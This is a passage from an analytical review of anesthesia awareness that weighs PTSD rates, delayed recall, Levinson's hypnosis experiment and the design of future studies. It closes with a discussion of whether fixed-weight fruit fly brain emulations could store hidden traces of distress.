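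| Samuelsson and colleagues | 46, found among 2,681 surgical patients | Telephone interview about seven symptoms | 15 had had late symptoms (33%), 1 a diagnosis of PTSD (2%) | No comparison group |
| Leslie and colleagues | 7 of the 13 in the trial | Diagnostic interview | 5 had PTSD (71%) | 3 of 25 had PTSD (12%) |
| Laukkala and colleagues | 9 with documented awareness | Diagnostic interview and questionnaires | No excess of psychiatric illness | 9 matched patients |
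| Whitlock and colleagues | 35 of the 68 in three trials | Symptom checklist, plus a check for the full pattern of PTSD | 15 above the screening cutoff (43%), 5 with the full pattern (14%) | 29 of 184 above the cutoff (16%), 14 with the full pattern (8%) |

### Why the rates differ

The rate of PTSD in the table runs from 2 to 71 percent. Small samples account for some of this. If a proportion *p* of *n* patients have PTSD, one standard way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

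(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. Osterman and colleagues found PTSD in 9 of 16 people, so *p* is 0.5625 and *n* is 16. This gives

(0.5625 + 0.1200 ± 0.2711) / 1.2401

or 0.33 to 0.77. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of aware patients, the true rate could have been anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

For Samuelsson and colleagues' 1 patient in 46, the same formula gives an interval of 0.4 to 11 percent. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is how the researchers found their patients. People who are still suffering have more reason to tell a researcher about an operation long ago, which would raise the rate in Osterman and colleagues' study. Samuelsson and colleagues avoided this problem but may have underestimated the rate, because they recruited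 people who had agreed to another operation, and someone with severe PTSD after awareness may refuse further surgery.

Recovery over time can't explain the difference between Osterman's and Laukkala's results, because both teams saw patients about 17 or 18 years after the event. But Laukkala's study was too small to be very reassuring. Even if none of its nine patients had PTSD, the true rate could be as high as 34 percent. In an editorial quoted by Medical News Today, George Mashour and a colleague recommended "cautious optimism" and a renewed effort to prevent and treat PTSD.

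Recruiting patients from a trial removes most of the self-selection, but many of them can't be found later or decline to take part. Leslie and colleagues' 71 percent is five of seven people. If the six patients they didn't assess had all been free of PTSD, the rate would have been 5 in 13, or 38 percent. Whitlock and colleagues had checklist results for about half of their aware patients. On the same assumption, their 14 percent would fall to 7 percent.

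The choice of measure matters too. A screening checklist is meant to miss few people with PTSD, so it also picks up many who have some symptoms but not the disorder. In Whitlock and colleagues' study, 43 percent of aware patients scored above the cutoff, but only a third of those had symptoms broad enough to fit a diagnosis. The difference in checklist scores between aware and unaware patients is much too large to attribute to chance. Chance could explain the difference in the full pattern of PTSD, which 14 percent of aware patients and 8 percent of unaware patients had (*p* ≈ 0.2 in a simple comparison), though the study was too small to rule out a real doubling.

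Patients who remembered nothing of their operations often had symptoms as well. Serious illness, pain and a hospital stay can themselves be traumatic, so PTSD after awareness is not necessarily caused by it. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* (Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa, 2024) followed 300 patients in Oman for a month after surgery. One had been aware, but 148 reported changes such as anxiety, irritability, nightmares or a fear of surgery.

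These changes were more common among the Omani patients who had received less than 1 MAC of inhaled anesthetic (63 percent) than among those who had received more (48 percent). The difference is a reason to do a better study, since it would be expected if light anesthesia left emotional traces that patients could not recall. It is not evidence of such traces, because the comparison did not account for the type of operation, which was itself strongly related to the symptoms, and the researchers did not monitor anyone's brain waves.

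A recent systematic review, *Post-Anesthesia Awareness and PTSD Risk*, does not narrow the range much. It includes eight studies from 2000 to 2025, with PTSD rates from 0 to 56 percent. It also describes a cohort of obstetric patients in which 33 percent of those who had been aware had a provisional diagnosis of PTSD after 30 days. If this is the English study that found awareness in 1 in 212 cesareans, it had 3,115 patients in all, so the 33 percent represents about five women at most. Thirty days is also early, since some patients' symptoms last only weeks.

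Guo and colleagues conclude that systematic interviews in recent cohorts have produced much lower rates of PTSD than the 30 to 70 percent in older series. Pandit and colleagues cite two overall estimates, of about 15 and 13 percent. Whitlock and colleagues found a similar rate of 14 percent, with a confidence interval of 6 to 29 percent. Their study is probably the best single guide because it was the largest to start from patients already identified in trials. PTSD therefore seems to affect a minority of patients who remember being awake, while a larger number have nightmares, anxiety or a fear of hospitals without meeting the criteria for the diagnosis.

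### Distress, dissociation and the fear of dying

How patients felt during the episode predicts later harm better than how long it lasted. In the audit, Pandit and colleagues rated each patient's later harm as none, low, moderate or severe. Moderate harm meant anxiety about future anesthesia or medical care that might affect daily life and would probably benefit from professional help. Of the 70 patients who had been distressed during the episode, 55 (79 percent) had moderate or severe harm, compared with 2 of the 68 (3 percent) who had not. The odds ratio is

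(55/15) / (2/66) = 121

The ratio is this large partly because the audit usually took both ratings from a single report, often written long after the operation. A patient who was having nightmares by then might well remember the episode as more frightening, or describe it in more detail. Still, Samuelsson and colleagues also found that patients who had reacted emotionally at the time were more likely to have late symptoms. Thirty of their 46 patients described such a reaction, most often helplessness, fear or panic.

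The audit found no clear link between distress and how long patients thought they had been awake. The median estimate was three minutes among patients who were distressed and one minute among the others, but the estimates varied so much that the difference was not significant. Patients could also be harmed without feeling pain. A quarter of those who reported only sounds or touch had moderate or severe harm, compared with half of those who reported pain, paralysis or both.

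How patients interpret the experience seems to matter a great deal. Some believed they were dying or permanently paralyzed, and two thought they were already dead. One patient felt no pain and denied feeling paralyzed, but described "being alive only in the head", as if in a crypt. This patient had a psychotic episode after the operation and developed PTSD. Another was in pain and couldn't speak, but knew that surgical patients are supposed to be paralyzed and later wasn't worried about having another anesthetic.

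Both Osterman's and Whitlock's teams found that dissociation predicted PTSD. Dissociation means feeling cut off from one's body or surroundings, or feeling that events are unreal. Whitlock's team also found more symptoms in patients who thought their lives were in danger during surgery, had poor social support, or had previously had PTSD symptoms or mental health treatment. Awareness remained a predictor after they accounted for these factors. Their patients described the dissociation about two years after the operation, so current symptoms may have affected these memories too.

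### Paralysis and failed attempts to move

In the audit, two-thirds of distressed patients said paralysis was the main cause of their distress, while 11 percent mentioned pain without paralysis. Of the 22 patients who felt both paralysis and pain, 17 were distressed. Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo, in *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, report that 46 percent of British general anesthetics included a blocker, but 97 percent of the certain or probable cases of awareness involved one. Counting possible cases as well, the rate of awareness was 1 in 8,200 with a blocker (95 percent confidence interval 1 in 7,030 to 1 in 9,700) and 1 in 135,900 without one (1 in 78,600 to 1 in 299,000).

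The difference is much smaller when patients are interviewed. In a study of 11,785 patients that Chen, Peng and colleagues include in their review, 0.18 percent of patients given a blocker had been aware, compared with 0.10 percent of the others. Interviews found awareness about 15 times as often as the audit did among paralyzed patients, and about 136 times as often among those who could move. These ratios are rough because the study had only 18 cases of awareness, but they suggest that the audit's 17-fold difference overstates how much blockers raise the risk of awareness. Many unparalyzed patients may wake briefly, find it unremarkable and never mention it.

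Seventeen patients in the audit received a blocker by mistake before any anesthetic, and were briefly paralyzed while fully awake. In the audit's chapter on drug errors, Cook, O'Connor and Mackay report that these patients suffered more than any other group, both at the time and afterwards. Almost a fifth of all reports concerned the end of the operation, when the anesthetic had worn off before the blocker. Palmer, O'Sullivan and Radcliffe report in another chapter that the patient had been awake and paralyzed in 85 percent of these cases. The audit's reviewers judged most of them preventable, for example by using a nerve stimulator to check that the muscles had recovered before stopping the anesthetic.

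Pandit uses his idea that paralysis arouses the brain to explain why being paralyzed is so distressing. He bases the explanation on the work of the neuroanatomist Ray Guillery. When something touches or hurts the body, lower parts of the nervous system start a movement and send the cortex a copy of the command, called an efference copy. Signals from the muscles, joints and skin then show whether the movement happened. If these signals don't match the copy, the cortex becomes more active and sends further commands to correct the mismatch.

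In a lightly anesthetized patient who can move, a jerk of the arm may provide enough of a match to keep the cortex quiet. In a fully paralyzed patient, each failed command increases the mismatch and arouses the cortex further, until the patient is awake and struggling to move. Patients in forearm tests, who can still move one hand, fall in between. Pandit adds that patients with a spinal or epidural anesthetic are usually calm although they can't move their legs. The anesthetic also blocks sensation, so the cortex gets no signals that contradict its commands.

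Pandit acknowledges several weaknesses in his explanation. He devised it after the observations were known, and it does not yet make a prediction that could prove it wrong. Volunteers in experiments with partial paralysis and patients in forearm tests had all been told what to expect, which might explain their calm just as well. Guillery's broader idea that consciousness arises from movement is controversial. The account would also be weakened if unparalyzed patients under light anesthesia were found to respond to commands.

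Pandit states that psychological trauma after awareness occurred only in patients given neuromuscular blockers. But the audit's figures imply that only about 11 patients were aware without one. Even if none of the 11 was traumatized, the true rate of trauma among such patients could be as high as 28 percent.

The evidence from awake volunteers is also ambiguous. Pandit cites a 1993 experiment by Topulos and colleagues as evidence that trying to move while paralyzed is distressing. In the audit report, he and his colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that paralysis need not be distressing if people expect and understand it, although feeling unable to breathe usually is. Both can be true if failed movement commands arouse the brain but the person's interpretation determines whether that arousal becomes terror. That would fit the patient who knew that paralysis was part of surgery.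 But then the failed commands would explain at most why patients wake, not why some develop PTSD.

A simpler explanation for the audit's figures is that a paralyzed patient cannot alert the anesthetist by moving, so the episode continues. This explanation doesn't require paralysis to arouse the brain, and it predicts the helplessness that many patients describe. Both explanations could be right.

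### What early explanation and treatment can do

In one of the drug errors, the anesthetist realized what had happened and told the patient, "I know what's happening and I can fix it", before starting the anesthetic. The patient, who had feared dying from a stroke, had flashbacks for two or three days but few lasting effects. Pandit and colleagues therefore advise anesthetists who suspect awareness to speak to the patient at once. They think this probably does more good than giving a drug afterwards to erase the memory. The rat experiments lend this view some support, since isoflurane given after a shock did not erase the fear.

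They recommend that the anesthetist meet the patient after the operation, listen to the whole account, accept it as a genuine experience, express regret and investigate the cause. Staff should check for flashbacks, nightmares, new anxiety and depression within 24 hours and again after two weeks, and refer patients whose symptoms persist. Some patients in the audit were more upset by staff who dismissed the episode as a bad dream than by the episode itself. In Samuelsson and colleagues' study, a third of the patients who told staff or relatives about the episode encountered skepticism.

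The evidence that this kind of support prevents PTSD consists mainly of individual cases. *Post-Anesthesia Awareness and PTSD Risk* describes early support as apparently protective, but Pandit and colleagues found no overall relationship between the quality of care and later harm. That result is hard to interpret because most patients had received good care, leaving few others for comparison, and staff may have given the best care to patients who were already badly affected. When Pandit and colleagues recommended their support program, nobody had tested it.

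The evidence for treating established PTSD is stronger, though it comes mostly from people traumatized in other ways. In trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy, patients gradually confront the memory and the situations they avoid, and reexamine beliefs such as "I was dying". In eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, they recall the event while following a moving target with their eyes. Both treatments usually focus on a memory the patient can recall.

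## Delayed recall, and distress without recall

Some patients leave the hospital with no explicit memory of being awake during surgery and first remember it days or longer after the operation. This delayed recall is easily confused with delayed reporting, in which the patient has remembered all along but told no one. In both cases the patient says nothing for weeks and then describes being awake. Only delayed recall shows that the brain can hold a memory of surgery that the patient cannot yet retrieve. If the brain can do this, some patients might hold such a memory and never retrieve it.

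### Late memories and late reports

Asking everyone the same questions several times helps to separate delayed recall from distress without recall. Besides its three basic questions, the Brice interview now usually asks about dreams and the worst thing about the operation. None of the questions mentions being awake, so they don't suggest an answer. Researchers repeat the interview because memories of surgery are often fragile. Wang, Deeprose and colleagues (2013) explain in *Psychology in the operating theatre* that some become apparent only when more vivid memories of the hospital visit have faded.

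The best evidence for delayed recall comes from *Awareness during anaesthesia* (Sandin, Enlund and colleagues, 2000), in which a Swedish team interviewed 11,785 patients before they left the recovery room, after 1 to 3 days, and after 7 to 14 days. They found 18 cases of awareness. According to Pandit and colleagues, the first interview identified six, the second seven more and the third another five. In their own summary, the team wrote that a recovery-room interview could have found up to 11. In a later review, *Awareness 1960–2001*, Sandin says that memory was delayed by several days in half of the cases.

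So between 7 and 12 of the 18 patients described their experience only at a later interview. A few may have been too drowsy or reluctant to answer properly the first time, but an interviewer had asked all of them directly. Delayed recall therefore seems common among patients who eventually remember. The last interview identified 17 of the 18, which suggests that one interview after a week or two would miss few of the cases that three interviews find.

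Delays in the British audit were much longer. Patients made 34 percent of the 141 accepted reports on the day of the operation and 52 percent within a week, but 25 percent only after a year or more. Among everyone who contacted the audit, the longest delay was 62 years. For patients whose accounts had no supporting medical notes, the median delay was about 31 years, and more than a third of this group showed lasting psychological effects.

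Most of the very long delays probably reflect late reporting rather than late remembering. Interviews find far more cases than the audit did, so many patients who remember being awake evidently don't mention it unless asked. In 43 percent of the accepted reports, the patient first told an anesthetist other than the one who had treated them, most often one preparing them for another operation. An upcoming operation gives a patient who has said nothing for years a practical reason to speak. The audit doesn't establish how many patients remembered late, though, because they seldom explained why they had waited.

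A patient can also remember being awake only after a delay, and wait even longer to report it. Pandit and colleagues cite the account of a woman, Aaen, who woke during a cesarean section, forgot that she was having one, and thought she was being raped. Her memories returned over the following months as nightmares and flashbacks about choking. At first she refused to connect them with the anesthetic, and she did not tell her husband for more than six months.

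### Why a memory might come late

Drugs still in the body could explain why a patient remembers nothing in the recovery room but something the next day. They are a poor explanation for the five Swedish patients whose memories emerged only at the last interview, when most of the anesthetic had been gone for days.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that one memory can interfere with recall of another. A patient who is aware during surgery wakes at least twice, once during the operation and once afterwards. The second waking makes more sense and may be easier to remember at first. As the memory of it fades, the earlier waking becomes easier to recall. Psychologists have found similar improvements over time, called hypermnesia, in other kinds of memory. This explanation fits the Swedish timing better than leftover drugs do, but the interviewers didn't test it directly.

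A cue might also bring a memory back. This fits the number of patients who first reported a memory before another operation, some of whom also first became anxious then. But they may have remembered all along and reported it then because the appointment gave them an opportunity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have interviewed the same patients earlier and found no memory.

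Another theory is that people repress very traumatic memories. Scott, in *Awareness During General Anaesthesia* (1972), argued that an anesthetized patient might repress the memory but keep the emotion, which could then become general anxiety or attach to something unrelated. Repression is highly controversial, and it doesn't fit these cases well. It implies that memories of the worst experiences should take longest to emerge, yet the late memories Sandin and colleagues reported were often neutral, and the audit showed no clear link between delay and distress.

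Some late memories may start as vague fragments that the patient gradually interprets. One elderly patient in the audit reported on waking that they had heard voices and felt some pain. The next day the patient gave a clearer account, describing the agonizing pain of a knife slicing into skin. The patient may have recovered more of the memory overnight, or may have used knowledge of surgery to make sense of a few sensations, so a more detailed later account isn't necessarily more accurate.

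Vague answers can also change from one interview to the next. In *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section*, patients classed as possibly or unlikely to have been aware filled in a questionnaire after 24 hours and again after 72, and all of them chose different answers the second time. The number of cases therefore depends partly on how researchers classify vague reports. Under the scheme in *The relationship between different bispectral index and the occurrence of dreams*, a vague description counts as no awareness, as does a report of music or voices that the patient probably heard just before or after the operation.

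Repeated questioning could create a memory, because a question can supply false details. Pandit and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a film of a car crash. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher speeds than those whose question used the word "hit", and wrongly recalled broken glass. In another study, children who had never been to a hospital came to believe they had after researchers repeatedly encouraged them to answer questions about a visit.

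The Brice interview supplies much less information than this. Detailed questions usually come later, and only for patients who have already reported something. *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial*, for example, first asks these patients what they remember, then whether they heard voices, felt pain or tried to move. Still, repeating the interview might produce some false memories. A Spanish team that used repeated structured interviews found awareness in 1 patient in 100, several times the usual interview rate. The higher rate could mean better detection or more errors, and checking each late memory against what the staff said and did would help to show which.

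### Levinson's staged crisis

All of these patients eventually remembered something while awake. A much-cited 1965 experiment seemed to reveal memories that patients could recall only under hypnosis.

The idea came from clinical cases that the American gynecologist David Cheek described around 1960. The women had recovered badly from surgery and remembered nothing of it, but after Cheek hypnotized them, they allegedly repeated negative remarks the surgical team had made about them (Jelicic, 1992). Bernard Levinson, a South African psychiatrist and former anesthetist, decided to stage such a remark during surgery on ten dental patients under thiopental, nitrous oxide and ether. When brain-wave recordings indicated deep anesthesia, he interrupted the operation and announced that the patient's lips were much too blue and that he was going to give more oxygen. Surgery then continued, and all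 ten patients recovered uneventfully.

A month later, none of the patients could recall anything from the operation. Levinson then hypnotized them and told them to relive it. Four repeated the words spoken during surgery almost exactly. Another four became severely anxious, and the last two denied hearing anything.

Later accounts differ about the four anxious patients. Wang and colleagues say they had "some recall", and Hansen counts them as having perceived the remark, which brings the total to 80 percent. But Levinson's own description, which Loftus, Schooler and colleagues (1985) quote in *Memory for Events Occurring Under Anesthesia*, mentions only their anxiety while reliving the operation. If the staged crisis caused that anxiety, they would have retained the fear without being able to recall the words. But reliving an operation under hypnosis might frighten someone who had heard nothing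 alarming.

Levinson had no control group. He could have made a harmless remark to half of the patients and compared how many in each group became anxious. He also carried out the staged crisis and the hypnosis himself, so he knew which words he hoped to hear. Four nearly exact repetitions are hard to explain by guesswork, but a hypnotist who knows the answer can give it away through hints and leading questions.

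Hypnosis makes this problem worse. Loftus and colleagues cite a review in which controlled experiments consistently failed to show that hypnosis improves memory, and other research in which it created false memories. They also describe civil suits against a California anesthesiologist accused of sexually assaulting women during surgery. Most of the women remembered nothing about their operations. One who at first recalled nothing described an assault after hypnosis. A memory that first appears this way is poor evidence of whether the assault happened.

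Levinson also couldn't show that the patients were unconscious during the remark, although he monitored their brain waves. Even if the memories were real, the patients might have been briefly awake and later forgotten it.

### What happened when others tried

Several early experiments found no memory of material presented under anesthesia, but the material was harmless. McIntyre played patients a complicated story, and Brice, Hetherington and Utting played choir and piano music. Terrell and colleagues used numbers, jokes and riddles, and found no memory of them even when they questioned patients under hypnosis. Scott objected that none of this material gave patients a reason to pay attention, whereas Levinson's remark suggested that their lives were in danger.

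Loftus and colleagues' own experiment illustrates Scott's point. An anesthetist read 100 unrelated words to one patient, an experimental psychologist, during an operation on her uterus. On three later tests, she had to pick the word she had heard from each pair, and got 53, 53 and 45 percent right, where guessing would give 50. A month later, she scored over 90 percent on a new list she heard while awake. But a doctor who had taken part in the operation also scored 50 percent, and said she had been absorbed in the surgery. If someone who was awake can fail to recognize the words, a patient's failure to recognize them doesn't show that she was unconscious.

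Chortkoff, Gonsowski and colleagues, including Levinson, repeated the staged crisis with proper controls in *Subanesthetic concentrations of desflurane and propofol suppress recall of emotionally charged information* (1995). They chose 22 volunteers who were easy to hypnotize and anesthetized each one twice, once with desflurane and once with propofol. The dose was 1.5 to 2 times the one at which that person stopped responding to commands. For an inhaled anesthetic, this higher dose is roughly half to two-thirds of MAC. The volunteers also received a neuromuscular blocker and a breathing tube.

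Each volunteer then heard a randomly chosen scene, either a neutral one or a crisis in which the oxygen supply had failed. The next day, interviewers questioned each volunteer for two hours, partly under hypnosis, without knowing which scene the volunteer had heard. They found no evidence that volunteers given either drug remembered the crisis.

This is much better evidence than Levinson's, and it counts against the idea that a threat to life reliably registers despite anesthesia. But it doesn't prove Levinson was wrong about his own patients. He used ether, which may affect memory differently, and his patients were having surgery, which can arouse the brain and release stress hormones. The volunteers had also agreed to an experiment, and might have found the crisis less alarming. Most importantly, the interviewers looked for memory of what was said, so they could have missed a learned fear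 not tied to any words.

### Symptoms with no memory at all

Some clinicians go further and claim that an operation can cause lasting symptoms in patients who never recall any of it. This is plausible because rats can become sensitized by shocks without remembering where they received them. Wang and colleagues refer to a series of published cases in which patients developed psychological problems after seemingly uneventful operations that they didn't remember. When clinicians reviewed the anesthetic records, they often found signs of inadequate anesthesia.

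Those records would be more persuasive if someone had also examined the records of similar patients who stayed well. A clinician who suspects awareness is likely to notice a gap in the anesthetic or a rise in heart rate, but the same may occur in many uneventful operations. Wang and colleagues also point out that implicit memory can affect behavior, but the experiments they cite used people who were awake, and small changes in behavior are very different from lasting illness.

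One of Cheek's cases, which Scott retells, shows how hard it is to trace a symptom to an operation. A boy who had heart surgery at three and a half grew up healthy, except that he became extremely short of breath during sports and his pulse exceeded 120. At ten, under hypnosis, he answered Cheek's questions by lifting one finger for yes and another for no. He recalled a doctor using long words and then saying something about "not being able to fix it". Cheek explained that the boy had misunderstood, and the breathlessness went away and had not returned by the time he was 18.

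The boy may have heard the remark. But he had also watched his grandfather die of heart failure before the operation, which could have made him anxious about his own heart. Reassurance would have helped in either case, so his recovery doesn't confirm the memory. Cheek was also asking yes-or-no questions about an event more than six years earlier.

Sandin writes that Meyer and Blacher described heart patients in 1961 who had woken paralyzed during surgery and afterwards suffered repeated nightmares, anxiety, irritability and a preoccupation with death. These symptoms clearly resemble PTSD, which doctors had not yet defined. The report supports a link between paralysis and later illness. It is weaker evidence about patients with no recall, because doctors usually rely on a patient's memory to learn that the patient woke paralyzed.

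Pandit and colleagues note that some patients develop phobias with no obvious connection to their awareness. If patients who don't recall being aware also develop such phobias, doctors may be missing many cases. This possibility also makes it harder to test whether awareness without recall causes harm, because almost any fear that appears after an operation could count as evidence that it does.

### Intensive care and brain injury

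Hansen argues more broadly that losing consciousness doesn't prevent psychological injury, citing other patients who were unconscious or sedated. He reports PTSD in 20 to 25 percent of patients after intensive care and in 27 percent after resuscitation, and PTSD symptoms in 35 percent of those on mechanical ventilation. Heavier sedation doesn't seem to protect them. PTSD is more common in patients who received benzodiazepines or were sedated for longer, and in those who don't remember being admitted to intensive care.

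The figures show that sedated patients can still develop PTSD, but not that the harm occurred while they were unconscious. Intensive care lasts days or weeks, and many patients drift in and out of consciousness, sometimes tied to a bed with a tube in their throat and unable to speak. The sickest patients also tend to be sedated longest and remember least, so severe illness could explain both the missing memories and the PTSD.

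Many of these patients also remember something, even if it never happened. Hansen himself notes that PTSD is associated with frightening delusional memories, such as having been a prisoner of war. These are explicit memories that patients can describe, so they are not evidence of distress without recall. They are still a good reason to ask patients about hallucinations as well as real events.

Hansen includes traumatic brain injury in the same argument. This comparison is even harder to interpret, because the injury itself can cause irritability, poor sleep and difficulty concentrating, which are also symptoms of PTSD. In addition, a person who remembers nothing of a car crash may still remember waking in an ambulance or learning that a passenger died.

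Surgical patients can be distressed for reasons other than awareness, including pain, complications and a frightening diagnosis. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with no recall of their operations, 110 would have responded to the isolated forearm test. If 8 percent of patients normally develop PTSD for other reasons, the group would have 80 cases. If the 110 had twice the usual risk, there would be about nine more. A psychiatrist who saw all 89 patients could not tell which nine were the additional cases, and could easily attribute the wrong ones to the anesthetic. Case reports therefore can't establish that awareness without recall causes PTSD, even if it does.

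### A study that could test the claim

The patients to follow up are those who respond during surgery but remember nothing afterward. Wang and colleagues describe early forearm studies by Ian Russell in which 44 percent of patients given a once-common anesthetic responded at some point. Almost all remembered nothing of the operation. Wang and colleagues give no figures for these patients' later symptoms. Pandit and colleagues' 2014 report lists the effect of implicit memories on patients' well-being as a subject for research.

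In a suitable study, researchers would measure anxiety and PTSD symptoms before surgery, then use the forearm test repeatedly during the operation and ask anyone who responded whether they were in pain. Over the following month, they would use Brice interviews to identify patients who recalled anything, and analyze those patients separately. After perhaps six months, interviewers who didn't know which patients had responded during surgery would assess everyone for PTSD.

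The number of responders needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*k*] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate of PTSD in responders, *p*₀ is the rate in other patients, and *k* is the number of other patients for each responder. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 11 percent of patients respond, *k* is about 8. To detect a doubling of PTSD from 8 to 16 percent, the study would need

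7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.0092) / 0.0064 ≈ 176 responders

or about 1,600 patients in all. If a third dropped out, it would have to recruit 2,400. The international forearm study of 338 patients had only about 37 responders.

The doubling might apply only to patients in pain, who made up nearly half of the responders in that study. The average rate among responders would then be about 12 percent, and a study would need about 560 responders to detect the difference, which means enrolling about 5,100 patients before allowing for dropouts. Comparing the patients in pain with those who never responded would reduce the total to about 3,100 patients.

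Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because illness could explain it. Very ill patients may receive less anesthetic, which could make them more likely to respond, and their illness could also cause later symptoms. Researchers could match patients by type of surgery, health and dose, but might miss other differences. Randomly assigning patients to anesthetic methods with different response rates would avoid this problem, but most patients in both groups would not respond, so the difference in PTSD between the groups would be small. If one method reduced responses from 15 to 5 percent, a doubled risk among responders would change the overall rate of PTSD by less than one percentage point. Detecting that would take about 20,000 patients in each group.

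Randomizing sounds would be more practical. During the operation, researchers could play each patient one of two unfamiliar sounds, chosen at random, whenever the surgeon did something likely to hurt. Weeks later, they could play both sounds and measure skin conductance. A stronger reaction to the sound from the operation would show that the patient had stored something about it. Researchers could also compare this reaction with the reaction to a sound played during painless moments, which would help show whether the patient had learned a fear. This design would not detect stress sensitization. The anesthetist would also have to deepen the anesthetic as soon as a patient responded, so the study could measure only the effects of short episodes.

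## Whether distress in a sedated brain emulation could leave a hidden trace

Nobody has yet run a study that could show whether forgotten distress during surgery harms patients. For brain emulations there is nobody to study, because no one has emulated a human brain. We can still ask what would have to be true for the same thing to happen in one. Suppose an operator puts an emulation under emulated sedation by changing its parameters to reproduce the effects of a sedative or anesthetic drug. Something distressing happens in the meantime, and the emulation reports nothing, then or later. It could still carry a hidden trace, a lasting change that affects its later states but that it cannot report as a memory, if five premises hold:

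1. The emulation reproduces the brain's plasticity, so its activity changes its connections. *This depends on how people build it.*
2. Emulated sedation can leave distress in place. *Inferred from patients.*
3. Emulated sedation can block explicit memory without blocking all plasticity. *Inferred from patients and rats.*
4. Some of the changes outlast the sedation. *Inferred from rats, with weaker support from patients.*
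5. Those changes affect later states. *Inferred mainly from rats.*

All five must hold in the same episode, and the distressing event must cause the changes. If the sedation itself altered the connections, that would be a side effect, not a trace of the event.

### What present models can store

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. A hidden trace may not affect outputs for a long time, so a simulation of a person could lack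 the trace and still seem accurate.

In favor of the first premise, an emulation needs plasticity to learn anything that lasts. Without it, a copy of a human brain could not learn a new name or a new skill. But an emulation reproduces the brain only at a chosen level of detail, and its builders can choose a level that leaves plasticity out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a scale with four levels, and the level limits how long an event could leave a trace:

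| Plasticity in the model | What an event can change | How long a trace could last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the current activity | As long as the activity continues |
| Short-term | How strongly a recently used connection responds | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Long-term | The strength of connections | Hours, days or longer |
| Full | Strength, and which connections exist | As long as the new wiring survives |

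In a common model of short-term plasticity, each connection has a pool of resources that shrinks with use and then refills. Models of long-term plasticity often use the timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. The connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first fires tens of milliseconds before the second, and weaker if it fires just after. Such a rule could link a sound to a shock, as the amygdala does in fear conditioning.

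Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate how much computing power emulations would need. Their "moderately complex" version includes short-term plasticity but no lasting changes, and they consider it far from full biological realism. An emulation built to that specification could not retain a learned fear overnight. Lasting changes are hard to model partly because data are lacking. A wiring diagram shows the connections at a single moment, but long-term plasticity involves chemical changes over hours or days that are hard to observe in living tissue.

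A wiring diagram may not be enough to reproduce even ordinary activity. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that scientists have the complete diagram of a small worm's nervous system but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. Models of the worm do reproduce some of its behavior, but Deng's example is still a good reason not to assume that a model with the original's wiring also has its plasticity.

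Most models also omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline adjust how neurons respond and how easily connections change. Without noradrenaline's effect on the amygdala, a model with plastic connections might learn to link a sound with a shock, but learn no more from a terrifying shock than from a mild one. Stress hormones come largely from the body, so an emulation of the brain alone would need a substitute for them. If stress sensitization depends on these hormones, an emulation without them might be able to acquire a specific fear but not a stronger response to threats in general.

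### Two fly models with fixed weights

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections, built from the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that raises part of the fly's mouthparts also fired. They checked 164 of the model's predictions in experiments, and 91 percent were correct.

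Three rules determine what each neuron does:

d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*))/*T*

d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g*ᵢ/*τ*

*g*ᵢ ← *g*ᵢ + *w*ⱼᵢ whenever neuron *j* fires

Here *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i*, *V* is its resting voltage and *g*ᵢ is the input it receives from other neurons. The weight *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold 7 millivolts above rest, and its voltage then resets.

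The connection weights, *w*, affect the model's activity, but no rule changes them. After 15 simulated shocks, every connection would be exactly as strong as before, so the model cannot store a trace in its weights.

It can carry activity forward, though usually not for long. The input *g* fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. If a neuron is just below its threshold when its input ends, its voltage after 100 milliseconds is only

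7 × *e*^(−100/20) ≈ 0.05 millivolts

above rest. Neurons in this model don't fire unless something activates them, so the whole brain soon falls silent without input.

Activity can last longer if neurons keep exciting one another. Shiu and colleagues mention a similar model that reproduced the fly's ring attractor, a circuit whose sustained activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. An event during sedation could likewise affect later states if the activity it started was still circulating when the sedation ended. Such a trace would disappear as soon as the activity stopped, unlike a change in weights, which can persist even when no neurons are firing.

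In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly that follows taste cues toward food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Before the fly started walking, the company trained its leg controllers to imitate real flies. The company describes plasticity, learning and internal state as "largely missing" and gives no rule for changing the brain's weights, so the weights presumably stay fixed, as in the original model.

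The virtual fly's past can still affect its future through its surroundings rather than through a trace in its brain. If it moved away from the food during a simulated shock, it would start from a different place afterwards, and dust that had settled on it would still be there.

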